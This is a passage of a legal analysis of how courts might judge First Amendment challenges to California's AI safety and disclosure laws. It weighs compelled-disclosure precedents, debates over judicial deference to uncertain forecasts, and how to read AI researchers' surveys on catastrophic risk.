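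States defending AI laws probably can't rely on *Moody*. NetChoice struggled because social media laws cover many kinds of sites with different functions. SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of large developers and are the same for each. The Ninth Circuit allowed the facial challenge to the design code's reporting duty partly because it raised the same First Amendment problem for every business it covered. A developer suing in its own name would also avoid NetChoice's difficulty in speaking for other people. The court would then be more likely to consider the evidence.

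Batchelder's point about data could help the state at that stage. AI developers run many of the most informative tests of their own models and decide how much to publish. A developer that calls the state's evidence thin while keeping its own results private is in much the same position as the platforms. The argument is especially useful for defending SB 53, because publishing risk assessments would supply some of the missing information. It is weaker support for keeping a model off the market.

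A developer should also think hard before giving up discovery and expert witnesses, both of which NetChoice gave up. Cross-examination might have shown how little evidence the best studies contain about a 15-year-old on Instagram. A state facing strict scrutiny has as much reason to want experts, because it carries the burden of proof and few judges are likely to be as generous as Clay. It should cite the doubts in its own sources before the developer does, because Shelby used the advisory's caveats against Utah.

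Even with a good record, a state defending a forecast of catastrophe is in a weaker position than Ohio was. It has nothing comparable to the data on hundreds of thousands of young social media users, or to the gradual spread of Facebook, which served as a natural experiment. Even under Clay's lenient standard, California would need more evidence than Ohio did because the danger is novel.

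## Judging compelled risk disclosures when the science is disputed

Disagreement among experts can leave a disclosure law more open to legal challenge than a law on conduct, even though making a developer publish information looks like the mildest thing a state can do. If California restricted a weedkiller because a respected scientific body linked it to cancer, the makers would gain little under rational-basis review by finding scientists who disagreed. When California instead tried to make them print a cancer warning, scientific disagreement was their best argument, and they won.

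Zauderer review requires that a compelled disclosure be "uncontroversial," so a company that can show a real scientific dispute may have the law judged under a stricter test.

### What Zauderer asks, and what follows if the state falls short

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that women injured by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he left out that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission, reasoning that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about what it offers.

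A judge applying that case to another law must first decide whether the required speech is commercial. Advertisements clearly are, but Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts disagree about what else counts. If the speech is not commercial, the Ninth Circuit normally applies strict scrutiny.

If the speech is commercial but the required message is disputed or a matter of opinion, the state cannot rely on *Zauderer*. Courts usually apply the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* instead, which some disclosure laws pass. A law requiring a factual, uncontroversial message can still fail if the duty is unjustified or too burdensome. San Francisco lost on this ground in 2019 after requiring health warnings to fill 20 percent of an advertisement for sugary drinks, although its own evidence suggested that warnings half that size would work.

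### How NIFLA changed the meaning of "uncontroversial"

The meaning of "uncontroversial" shifted during the litigation over Berkeley's phone radiation notice. When the Ninth Circuit first upheld the notice in 2017, in *CTIA v. Berkeley*, it said the word referred to whether a statement was accurate, not to how people reacted to it.

The Supreme Court rejected such a simple reading a year later in *NIFLA v. Becerra*. Under that decision, an accurate statement can be controversial because of its subject. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was true, five justices refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial'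 topic."

The justices also struck down a separate notice telling women that a center had no medical license. They found California's reason for it purely hypothetical, since the state had not shown that women were confused about this. A developer would probably quote that passage against any disclosure law based on forecasts. A state defending such a law could answer that it has evidence from tests and incidents, which California lacked in *NIFLA*. It could also cite the majority's assurance that the ruling did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible."

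After *NIFLA*, the justices sent the Berkeley case back to the Ninth Circuit, which upheld the notice again in 2019. The notice was literally true, the majority reasoned, and it did not make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy." Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought customers would take the whole notice to mean that phones in pockets were dangerous, which the city had not shown. Berkeley had by then dropped a sentence claiming a greater risk to children, after a trial judge blocked it for conflicting with federal law. This left the city defending a statement about federal guidelines, which was much easier than defending a claim about what radiation does to the body. (Another ruling in 2020 blocked the remaining notice, again because of federal law.)

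*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required social media companies to write reports on how they handle hate speech and misinformation. California argued that the law only required facts about a product. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and applied strict scrutiny, because a company had to reveal its opinion on what counts as hate speech to answer in the state's categories. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the panel suggested that California could have required companies to publish their existing policies.

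### Cancer warnings and cigarette warnings

Two cases about Proposition 65, California's law on toxic chemicals, depended on scientific disagreement. The law requires a warning when a product contains a chemical "known to the state" to cause cancer. Acrylamide, which is on the state's list, causes cancer in laboratory animals, but studies of people's diets have not found a clear link. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped new lawsuits over missing acrylamide warnings. It found the warning controversial because reputable scientists disagreed about the danger. It also thought shoppers would misunderstand the word "known," because Proposition 65 lets the state call a chemical a known cause of cancer based on animal studies alone.

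The glyphosate case is closer to the situation with AI because official bodies had reached opposite conclusions. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller as "probably carcinogenic to humans," based on limited evidence in people and stronger evidence in animals. The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer, and regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia and Japan broadly agreed.

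The cancer agency and the regulators were partly answering different questions. The agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while regulators ask whether it does at the doses people encounter. Both could be right, but a shopper reading a label probably wouldn't see the difference.

California tried to solve the problem by drafting a warning that gave the cancer agency's classification of glyphosate and then said that the Environmental Protection Agency and others disagreed. In 2023 a divided Ninth Circuit panel still found the warning controversial, because its overall message was that glyphosate is dangerous, a view most regulators rejected. The warning then failed intermediate scrutiny, partly because California could publish its own view without making companies do it.

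Cigarette companies had a much weaker argument because the science on smoking is settled. A federal rule required written warnings, with color pictures of the diseases smoking causes, on the top half of the front and back of each pack. The companies objected that the pictures were meant to provoke emotion. The Fifth Circuit held in *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2024) that the warnings were factual and uncontroversial even if they were upsetting. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the Supreme Court left that outcome in place and declined to revisit the scope of *Zauderer*.

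None of these rulings specifies how many scientists must disagree before a warning becomes controversial. In the glyphosate case, most regulators disagreed with the state, so a court could treat a warning differently if most experts supported it and a few did not. But too many prominent researchers are skeptical of AI catastrophe for a state to treat them as a fringe.

### Warning labels on social media

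States are now testing the same rule with warnings about social media, where researchers disagree about the size and cause of the harm. A Colorado law required platforms to show young users notices about how social media affects their brains and health when they had spent an hour on the platform in a day or were using it late at night. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked the law in a suit by NetChoice. He did not accept that the notices were uncontroversial, because the effect of social media on children is in dispute.

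Minnesota's law, which also drew a lawsuit, requires a mental health warning each time someone opens a platform. New York's, which NetChoice is also challenging, covers platforms with features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. A state could try to make its label more factual by attributing the warning to the Surgeon General. The glyphosate case suggests this would not be enough in the Ninth Circuit, but none of these three states is there. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has been more receptive to disclosure laws and upheld mandatory calorie counts on restaurant menus in 2009.

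### Climate reports and the line between facts and forecasts

The closest precedent for a developer's risk assessment is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit's November 9, 2026 ruling on two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report how climate change threatens their finances.

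The court allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's operations that matter to investors. As WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains, the court applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether it could use the more lenient *Zauderer* test. It credited studies showing that mandatory reporting of this kind had reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

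Two other duties probably violated the First Amendment. One required companies to report emissions by suppliers, customers and other outsiders. The court considered this reporting too remote from a company's own business to be commercial speech. The state had also offered no relevant evidence that reporting those emissions would reduce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

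The other was all of SB 261. The court thought the law made companies answer a "speculative and contested policy question." Companies had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The law failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary reports or, if it wanted lower emissions, regulated emissions directly.

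Scientists agree far more about climate change than about AI catastrophe, but SB 261 still failed, because the court objected to the kind of judgment the state demanded. So even a consensus that AI is dangerous might not save a law that makes companies publish forecasts.

This ruling is preliminary and could change. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked all of SB 253. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that he argued facts about a company do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. The trial court must also decide whether the duty to report outsiders' emissions can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the court could block the valid duties too. A legislature that ties a factual AI report to a forecast would run the same risk.

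### xAI v. Bonta

The leading First Amendment case on AI disclosure concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics, such as where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and it does not require developers to predict anything. xAI sued in federal court in Los Angeles on December 29, 2025. Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries instead of suing.

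On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A hospital might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that the law's real aim was to expose bias in training data, which would make the subject political. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that the statute did not mention bias.

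Bernal then chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test over *Zauderer*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints his reasoning. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits." Evidence might later show that general summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law demands more than it needs to.

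According to Transformer, xAI argues on appeal that the law discriminates against its viewpoint and should face strict scrutiny, while California wants the court to apply the most lenient test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which supports the state, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. Its brief also says that xAI has already complied without apparent harm, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

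The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. The judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

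A win for California would help the state defend the factual parts of SB 53, but it might do little for the parts that require a developer to judge how dangerous its model is.

### A duty to publish a safety framework

Suppose a company writes in its SB 53 framework that it tests every new model for help with biological weapons before release. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero and one who puts it at 50 percent can agree on whether that statement is true. Split forecasts therefore probably don't make the duty to publish it controversial. *X Corp.* supports this conclusion, because the court hinted that states may require companies to publish their existing policies.

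The developer's better argument is that the state has chosen the categories of risk to be disclosed. A company that considers talk of AI catastrophe absurd must still publish thresholds for deciding whether a model could cause one, and so appears to concede that the danger is real. A developer that has no such thresholds must also create them, which goes beyond disclosing an existing policy.

This argument has some force after *X Corp.*, but SB 53 defines catastrophe by deaths, dollar losses and specific acts, which leaves less room for political judgment than "hate speech" does. It also lets each company set its own thresholds and say that it thinks the risk is tiny. A court could reasonably treat the framework as commercial speech and apply intermediate scrutiny. California would then need evidence, like the studies on emissions reporting, that publishing frameworks changes what developers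 do.

### A duty to report an assessment of catastrophic risk

SB 53's duty to summarize risk assessments is harder to defend, because "assessment" can mean either a test result or a forecast. A company that reports that its model completed 12 of 20 hacking tasks is stating a fact about its product. If it must also estimate how likely the model is to contribute to 50 deaths, it is making a prediction that experts disagree about, and *Sanchez* becomes a serious problem for the requirement.

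California could argue that the company reports only its own view and never has to endorse the state's, although the companies in *Sanchez* were also giving their own views. A more promising argument is that SB 53 covers risks from the developer's own product, whereas SB 261 covered risks to a company's business from the outside world. This argument fits loss of control fairly well, since the danger comes from the model itself. It fits misuse less well because whether a model contributes to a terrorist attack depends partly on what strangers do with it, much as a company's wider emissions depend on its suppliers and customers.

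The commercial link is also weaker than in *xAI v. Bonta*. A summary of training data helps customers decide whether a model suits the job, but most of the people a biological attack would kill are not choosing a model. California could reply that business customers and investors care whether a product might cause a billion dollars in damage.

Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, California could argue that voluntary reporting leaves out what developers would prefer to hide. It would have more trouble answering the suggestion in *Sanchez* that a state can regulate the harm directly. Its best answer is that a law limiting dangerous releases would burden developers far more than a reporting requirement does.

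The state could defend the duty more easily if it read it as requiring a summary of the tests a developer has run, their results and the safeguards the developer added. Conflicting forecasts would matter much less to such a summary. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to tie disclosures to how companies develop and use their products, and not to make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

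### A duty to carry a warning about extinction

None of the three state safety laws requires developers to warn users that AI may cause human extinction. If one did, the state would argue that "may" is literally true as long as the chance is above zero, and that serious researchers believe it is. Berkeley successfully defended a warning that used the word "may," and the Court in *NIFLA* did not question familiar safety warnings.

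But Berkeley could cite a federal guideline that a phone might exceed, and no such benchmark exists for extinction. An extinction warning is also hardly one that courts have "long considered permissible." The glyphosate warning failed even though an international scientific agency supported it and it mentioned the other side. A label saying that "many AI researchers" fear extinction would have the same weakness, because users would learn only one side of an unresolved dispute. Political leaders now argue about AI risk too, so the label's subject could make it controversial even if the science became clearer.

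The state would then have to show under *Central Hudson* or strict scrutiny that the extinction warning does some good. Smokers can protect themselves by quitting, but one person who stops using a chatbot barely changes the chance of extinction. The state could also publish the warning itself instead of requiring companies to carry it. Disagreement among forecasters would probably be enough to defeat the requirement, at least in the Ninth Circuit. A notice that a particular model had given testers working instructions for a cyberattack would be easier to defend, because even an expert who thinks extinction is impossible could accept it as true.

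## Weighing the arguments for deference and for independent judgment

Precedent will not settle every AI case. The Supreme Court has never said which test applies to a duty to publish a safety framework, or how much evidence a state needs when it predicts the first disaster of its kind. A judge facing those questions has to decide how far to trust the legislature's reading of a scientific dispute, and the older cases conflict on this. Parker (2013), in *Policing Procedure Before Substance*, found that the Court's trust in legislatures does not reliably match the standard of review. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), for example, the Court said it was applying a lenient test but rejected Congress's many findings that violence against women affects interstate commerce.

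### The case for trusting the legislature

Kennedy's practical reason for deference in *Turner* is that legislatures are better equipped than judges to gather evidence. This is hard to dispute, since a judge usually hears only the experts the two sides have hired. Even Parker, who wants courts to check the facts behind laws, accepts the point.

Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Judging under Uncertainty* (2006) that because judges know little about the effects of their own rulings, they should uphold a statute unless a clear and specific piece of constitutional text forbids it. That rule would undo most of modern free speech law, and few judges will go so far. His article *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015) is more useful here because it deals with government agencies that must act when nobody can put a probability on the outcomes. A court can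 fairly ask whether the agency looked hard enough for evidence, but it shouldn't demand a reason for the final choice when nobody could give one. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is a choice of this kind. Nobody can show that danger begins there rather than at half that number, but a law based on computing power has to draw the line somewhere. A developer could answer that the legislature was also free to leave speech alone, which is the First Amendment's default.

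Legislators also answer to voters and can amend a law next year if a forecast turns out wrong, whereas a constitutional ruling is much harder to undo. But Parker points out that elections push legislators to tell constituents what they want to hear. This makes laws that burden an unpopular minority especially suspect. Frontier developers are a weak example of a helpless minority, since several of the largest opposed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it.

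### Acting before there is proof

Some dangers cause harm before anyone can prove they exist. Cass Sunstein, another Harvard law professor, argued in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) that governments should sometimes take precautions against a catastrophe even if they can't estimate its probability. He also warned that precautions carry risks of their own. Holding back a model that would speed up drug research could lead to preventable deaths, but a requirement to publish a document carries much less of this risk.

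In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, weighed the costs and benefits of a particle collider on Long Island that a few critics feared could destroy the Earth. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, assumed a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, and concluded that the experiment would leave society about $100 million worse off. The law professor Eric Johnson redid the calculation in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), using $35,000 per life instead of $50,000 and yearly research benefits of $350 million instead of $250 million, and found a gain of $1.1 billion. Posner had admitted that his figure for the benefits was arbitrary. A judge who overruled a legislature based on such a calculation would only be replacing one set of guesses with another.

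The Supreme Court used a similar calculation in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), a free speech case in which it upheld prison sentences for Communist Party leaders who had conspired to advocate overthrowing the government. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, which the Court adopted, the government could restrict speech if "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justified doing so. The party had almost no chance of succeeding, but the imagined harm was so great that this hardly mattered. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) replaced that approach for people who advocate crime, and the government must now show that they intended to produce imminent lawless action and were likely to do so. SB 53 does not punish advocacy, so *Brandenburg* does not govern it. Still, a state that multiplies a tiny probability by the value of all human life will remind judges of *Dennis*, because the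 same multiplication could justify almost any restriction.

### Why rights call for a second look

Faigman, a law professor who filed a brief in *Gonzales v. Carhart*, argued that heightened scrutiny requires courts to review facts as well as law independently, because otherwise a legislature could shrink a right by finding whatever facts the legal test requires (Faigman 2006). He also argued that findings by Congress and by states deserve the same deference, and that neither deserves much when a law burdens a specially protected right. Treating the two equally helps California a little.

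Borgmann (2009), in *Rethinking Judicial Deference to Legislative Fact-Finding*, argues that legislatures are badly placed to weigh evidence dispassionately when they restrict controversial or minority rights, and that trial courts build a better record. In one of her case studies, Congress restricted indecency on the internet in 1996 without detailed findings or hearings on the provision's particular problems. When civil liberties groups sued, a three-judge court took evidence on how the internet worked and made 410 findings, 356 of which both sides had accepted. The Supreme Court relied on those findings when it struck down most of the restrictions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997).

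That record is impressive, but it concerned a technology people were already using. A trial could establish just as well what a current AI model does in a test. It would be less useful for settling what models will do in five years, because cross-examination can expose a bad argument without supplying the missing facts.

Deference to a forecast has also gone badly wrong. In 1942 General John DeWitt recommended removing people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast because he expected sabotage. None had happened, and he called this "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken." The Supreme Court accepted the military's judgment in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). About forty years later a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld intelligence that contradicted DeWitt's claims. The public was frightened, officials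 controlled which evidence the justices saw, and DeWitt's reasoning allowed no period without sabotage to count against his prediction.

Any forecast without a deadline can end up defended with DeWitt's reasoning, although it would be absurd to compare publishing a safety plan to internment. A researcher who treats a model's good behavior in tests as a sign that it is hiding something, with no other evidence, makes the same mistake. A state can avoid this by attaching dates and intermediate signs to its forecast. It might predict, for instance, that models will complete certain cyberattacks without help by 2028, and the forecast would lose credibility if they didn't.

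In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Vermeule and Eric Posner (Richard's son) questioned the argument about panic. They argued that judges may be just as frightened as everyone else in an emergency, and that fear sometimes makes a government deal with a threat it has neglected. *Korematsu* supports the first point, and it is also a reason to let judges see the contrary evidence, which the justices in that case were not shown.

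Araiza (2013), in *Deference to Congressional Factfinding in Rights-Enforcing and Rights-Limiting Legislation*, argues that courts should vary their deference to legislatures with the type of fact, the reason for trusting the legislature and the constitutional rule involved. He argues that they should look hardest at empirical findings, and be suspicious when findings fit the legal test too neatly or when a legislature changes its account of the facts without explaining why. He would have courts defer more where they have struggled to find the facts themselves. On this approach, a judge would closely examine a claim that today's models help people build weapons, and defer more to the state on a forecast. The state should be ready to explain why the legislature acted on risks that the California staff paper had called "speculative and remote" a few months earlier, even though that paper is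 not a legislative finding.

### Nuclear waste and the frontiers of science

The Supreme Court considered a problem similar to that of rare disasters in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed underground, would never leak. The Commission admitted this was uncertain because water might get in after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human digging. But its staff estimated that a meteor big enough to damage the site would hit a given square kilometer once in 50 trillion years. An appeals court rejected the assumption because it kept the uncertainty from affecting plant licensing decisions.

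The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science." A state would want to quote that line, but O'Connor narrowed it by also relying on the assumption's limited purpose and on the Commission having offset any optimism by overestimating how much radioactive gas would escape before the site was sealed.

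The Commission had also disclosed its doubts. Environmental Law Reporter (1983) explained that federal environmental regulations then called for a "worst case" analysis when there was significant uncertainty, and that case law required agencies to disclose what they didn't know. Nobody in the Supreme Court seriously disputed that the waste would probably stay put, whereas the parties in an AI case would dispute the forecast itself.

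The nuclear case didn't involve speech either. Fourteen years later, O'Connor wrote the dissent in *Turner*, insisting that judges examine Congress's predictions for themselves. Her two opinions are consistent if courts should stop deferring when a constitutional right is at stake. Adler defends that position in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (2021). He warns that expert agencies can develop tunnel vision, and that officials may present a policy choice as science to avoid defending it.

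The deference in *Baltimore Gas* also protected a prediction of safety. If a federal agency concluded that frontier models were harmless, the same rule would help it defend that conclusion against worried citizens. Deference can also last a long time when a forecast has no deadline. The prediction in *Baltimore Gas* is still untested more than forty years later, because the United States has no permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), a federal appeals court finally faulted the Commission for not considering what would happen if one never opened.

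### The lawsuit over the end of the world

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. They claimed that it could destroy the Earth in three ways, one of which was by producing a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether they were right. The suit could rest only on a law requiring environmental reviews of major federal actions, and the court found that the U.S. role in the collider was too small to qualify. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote in running the project. Judge Helen Gillmor acknowledged that scientists disagreed about the danger but wrote that the environmental law was not meant to bring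 their debate into court.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2010) ruled against Wagner on a different ground. It held that he needed a "credible threat of harm" to sue, and that a speculative fear was not enough.

The Ninth Circuit used that phrase in deciding who may bring a lawsuit, so a developer who quoted it against SB 53 would be applying it to a different question. A legislature does not need to show an injury before it passes a law, and a developer who must comply with the law has an obvious injury. *Sancho* is more useful for Gillmor's suggestion that such disputes belong in politics. That suggestion favors a state whose legislature has already acted, at least until the law burdens speech.

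### Johnson's tests for a court that can't judge the physics

Johnson was unhappy that no court had reached the merits. He argued that if judges always find a way to avoid such cases, scientists' shared decisions about acceptable risk escape legal scrutiny, but if judges stop anything they don't understand, any objector can halt a complicated experiment. He proposed that a court examine how the scientists had reached their conclusions, and named artificial intelligence among the future dangers that might require such a review.

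He would first ask whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly. The safety case for colliders had shifted several times. In 1999 physicists said the machines would be too weak to make black holes. By 2001 theorists thought the new collider might make them if space had extra dimensions. CERN then relied on the idea that such black holes would evaporate, until a respected physicist questioned it in 2004. By 2008 the argument depended partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars.

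Then a court would look for signs of faulty work, such as long chains of untested assumptions. One review of the Long Island collider described a risk below 1 in 5,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error," and was revised after a Cambridge physicist objected. Finally, Johnson would ask whether groupthink or fear for their careers kept scientists quiet, and whether those who wrote the safety reports had a stake in the project.

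These tests are fairly easy to apply to AI, and they give judges reasons to question experts on both sides. No settled theory predicts how a much more capable model will behave, so judges should doubt both confident forecasts of disaster and confident assurances of safety. A forecast of mass deaths rests on many more assumptions than a count of the hacking tasks a model completed. Court-ordered disclosure could show whether employees of AI companies feel free to voice their fears, and whether researchers at organizations devoted to AI risk feel free to say the risk is small. Judges should also ask who pays the experts on each side.

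Johnson also borrowed a point from the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who showed that when an expert's risk estimate is very low, the chance that the expert is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose an expert puts the yearly risk at one in a million. A judge sees a 1 percent chance that the expert's reasoning is flawed, in which case the judge would put the risk at 1 in 1,000. The combined risk is about 11 in a million. The same kind of doubt would usually lower a very high estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 50 percent, and a judge sees a 50 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the judge would put the risk at 1 percent. The combined risk is then about 25 percent.

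The main difficulty is that Johnson designed his tests to expose weaknesses in a promise of safety. His plaintiffs needed only to raise "serious questions" to get a preliminary injunction, but a state under strict scrutiny has to prove that a danger is real. Evidence that a developer's assurances are unreliable doesn't prove that, though it helps more under *Turner*'s easier standard.

A judge also can't infer much about the size of a risk from an expert's failure on these tests. Johnson's preliminary assessment went badly for CERN, although he thought a disaster very unlikely and left the decision to a judge. The collider has run for more than fifteen years without a disaster. That doesn't prove the critics had no point, but it suggests that a judge should use the tests to decide how much weight an expert deserves, not who is right.

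### Compromises, and where each would fail

**Courts could defer less as the burden on speech grows.** A court could accept modest evidence for a duty to report incidents, require more for a duty to publish risk assessments, and require strong evidence before it lets a state keep a model off the market. Justice Breyer proposed something similar in his dissent in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), a gun case. He would have weighed the law's burden on the right to bear arms against its benefits, and he accepted the city's predictions because the opposing studies showed only that those predictions were "controversial."

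This fits the result in *Turner*, but the *Heller* majority refused to balance interests that way, and judges often disagree about how large a burden is, as they did over Florida's social media law. Being forced to publish an opinion may cost a company almost nothing and still be a serious intrusion. The approach would also fail if a dangerous model appeared before anyone had good evidence about it, because the state would then need its strongest powers but have little proof to support using them.

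**Courts could defer more to laws that expire.** A court could uphold a law that is based on an uncertain forecast but expires after, say, five years, and expect the legislature to bring newer evidence if it renewed the law. Older cases give this some support. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), the Supreme Court said that a law justified by an emergency may stop being valid once the emergency ends. *Home Building & Loan v. Blaisdell* (1934) upheld a Minnesota law that delayed foreclosures during the Depression, partly because it was temporary. *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) struck down a formula in the Voting Rights Act that Congress had renewed in 2006 using data from the 1960s and 1970s.

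A review date would make a forecast easier to check, but five years without a disaster would hardly test it. If someone thought it equally likely that the yearly risk was 2 percent or 0.01 percent, five quiet years would lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50 percent to about 47. Reviewers would have to look at things that can change in five years, such as test results, smaller incidents and whether companies had altered their safety practices. SB 53 has no expiry date. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier developer," but that review concerns whom the law covers, not whether its forecast was right.

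Legislatures also tend to renew temporary laws. In 2001 Congress put expiry dates on sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. If a court reviewed a temporary law leniently, it would have to review the renewed law strictly, and a company would meanwhile have lost five years of whatever speech rights the law infringed.

**Judges could defer only if the legislature answered the opposing experts.** This is close to Parker's proposal, which borrows from corporate law, where judges defer more to a company's decision if directors with a conflict of interest have handed it to an independent committee. A legislature could earn similar deference by referring the science to an independent body such as the National Research Council, or by holding hearings with qualified experts on both sides. If it did neither, the judge would review the facts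 directly. In an AI case, a judge would look for a committee report explaining why legislators found the researchers who expect no catastrophe less convincing.

A judge can check much of this without deciding which researchers are right, and the rule would give developers a reason to testify before a law passes. It would fail if a legislature staged the hearing after making up its mind. To detect this, a judge would have to assess how good the answers to the critics were, which would mean evaluating the science. Independent experts may also be hard to find because so many leading researchers have worked for the companies the law would regulate. A court should probably defer more to a legislature that answered its critics seriously, but not strike down a law merely because it didn't, since a committee can handle its critics badly and still be right about the danger.

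## Reading surveys of AI researchers and forecasting tournaments

However much a court defers to a legislature, somebody has to decide what the evidence in the record is worth. For an AI law, that evidence will probably include a survey of AI researchers. A lawyer can accurately cite very different numbers from the same survey. In the best-known one, the answers to a single question have a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

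### What AI Impacts asked in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran that survey in the fall of 2023. It emailed every researcher it could find who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 18,459 of the emails went to working addresses and that 2,778 people, or 15 percent, replied.

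*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of question about disaster, and nearly every respondent answered one of each. For the first, respondents imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100 percent among long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. For the second, AI Impacts asked directly how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." It wrote three versions of this question and gave each respondent one at random.

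| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome from future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, once machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

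Most respondents never saw the 100-year version, so only about a quarter answered it. Some critics have wrongly assumed that most people refused to. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that on average 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

The phrase about disempowerment creates a bigger problem for a legislature. A person who gave 5 percent may have been imagining a future in which people survive but are no longer in control. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of each estimate refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. A legislative finding that "researchers see a 5 percent chance of human extinction" would therefore misstate the survey, and a developer's lawyers could use the error to challenge the law.

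They would also read the rest of the questionnaire, in which AI Impacts asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely."

### How wording changed the answers

In the second row of the table, researchers who considered only loss of control of AI gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than those who considered all causes combined. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the gap in the means is too large to attribute easily to chance. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The mean in the last row is unexpectedly low. An "extremely bad" outcome should be at least as likely as extinction or disempowerment, but the mean fell to 9 percent when people had to divide 100 percent among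 good and bad outcomes.

Wording had much larger effects on dates. When AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform people at every task, the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047. When it asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the forecast reached 50 percent in 2116. Even for the question about tasks, respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

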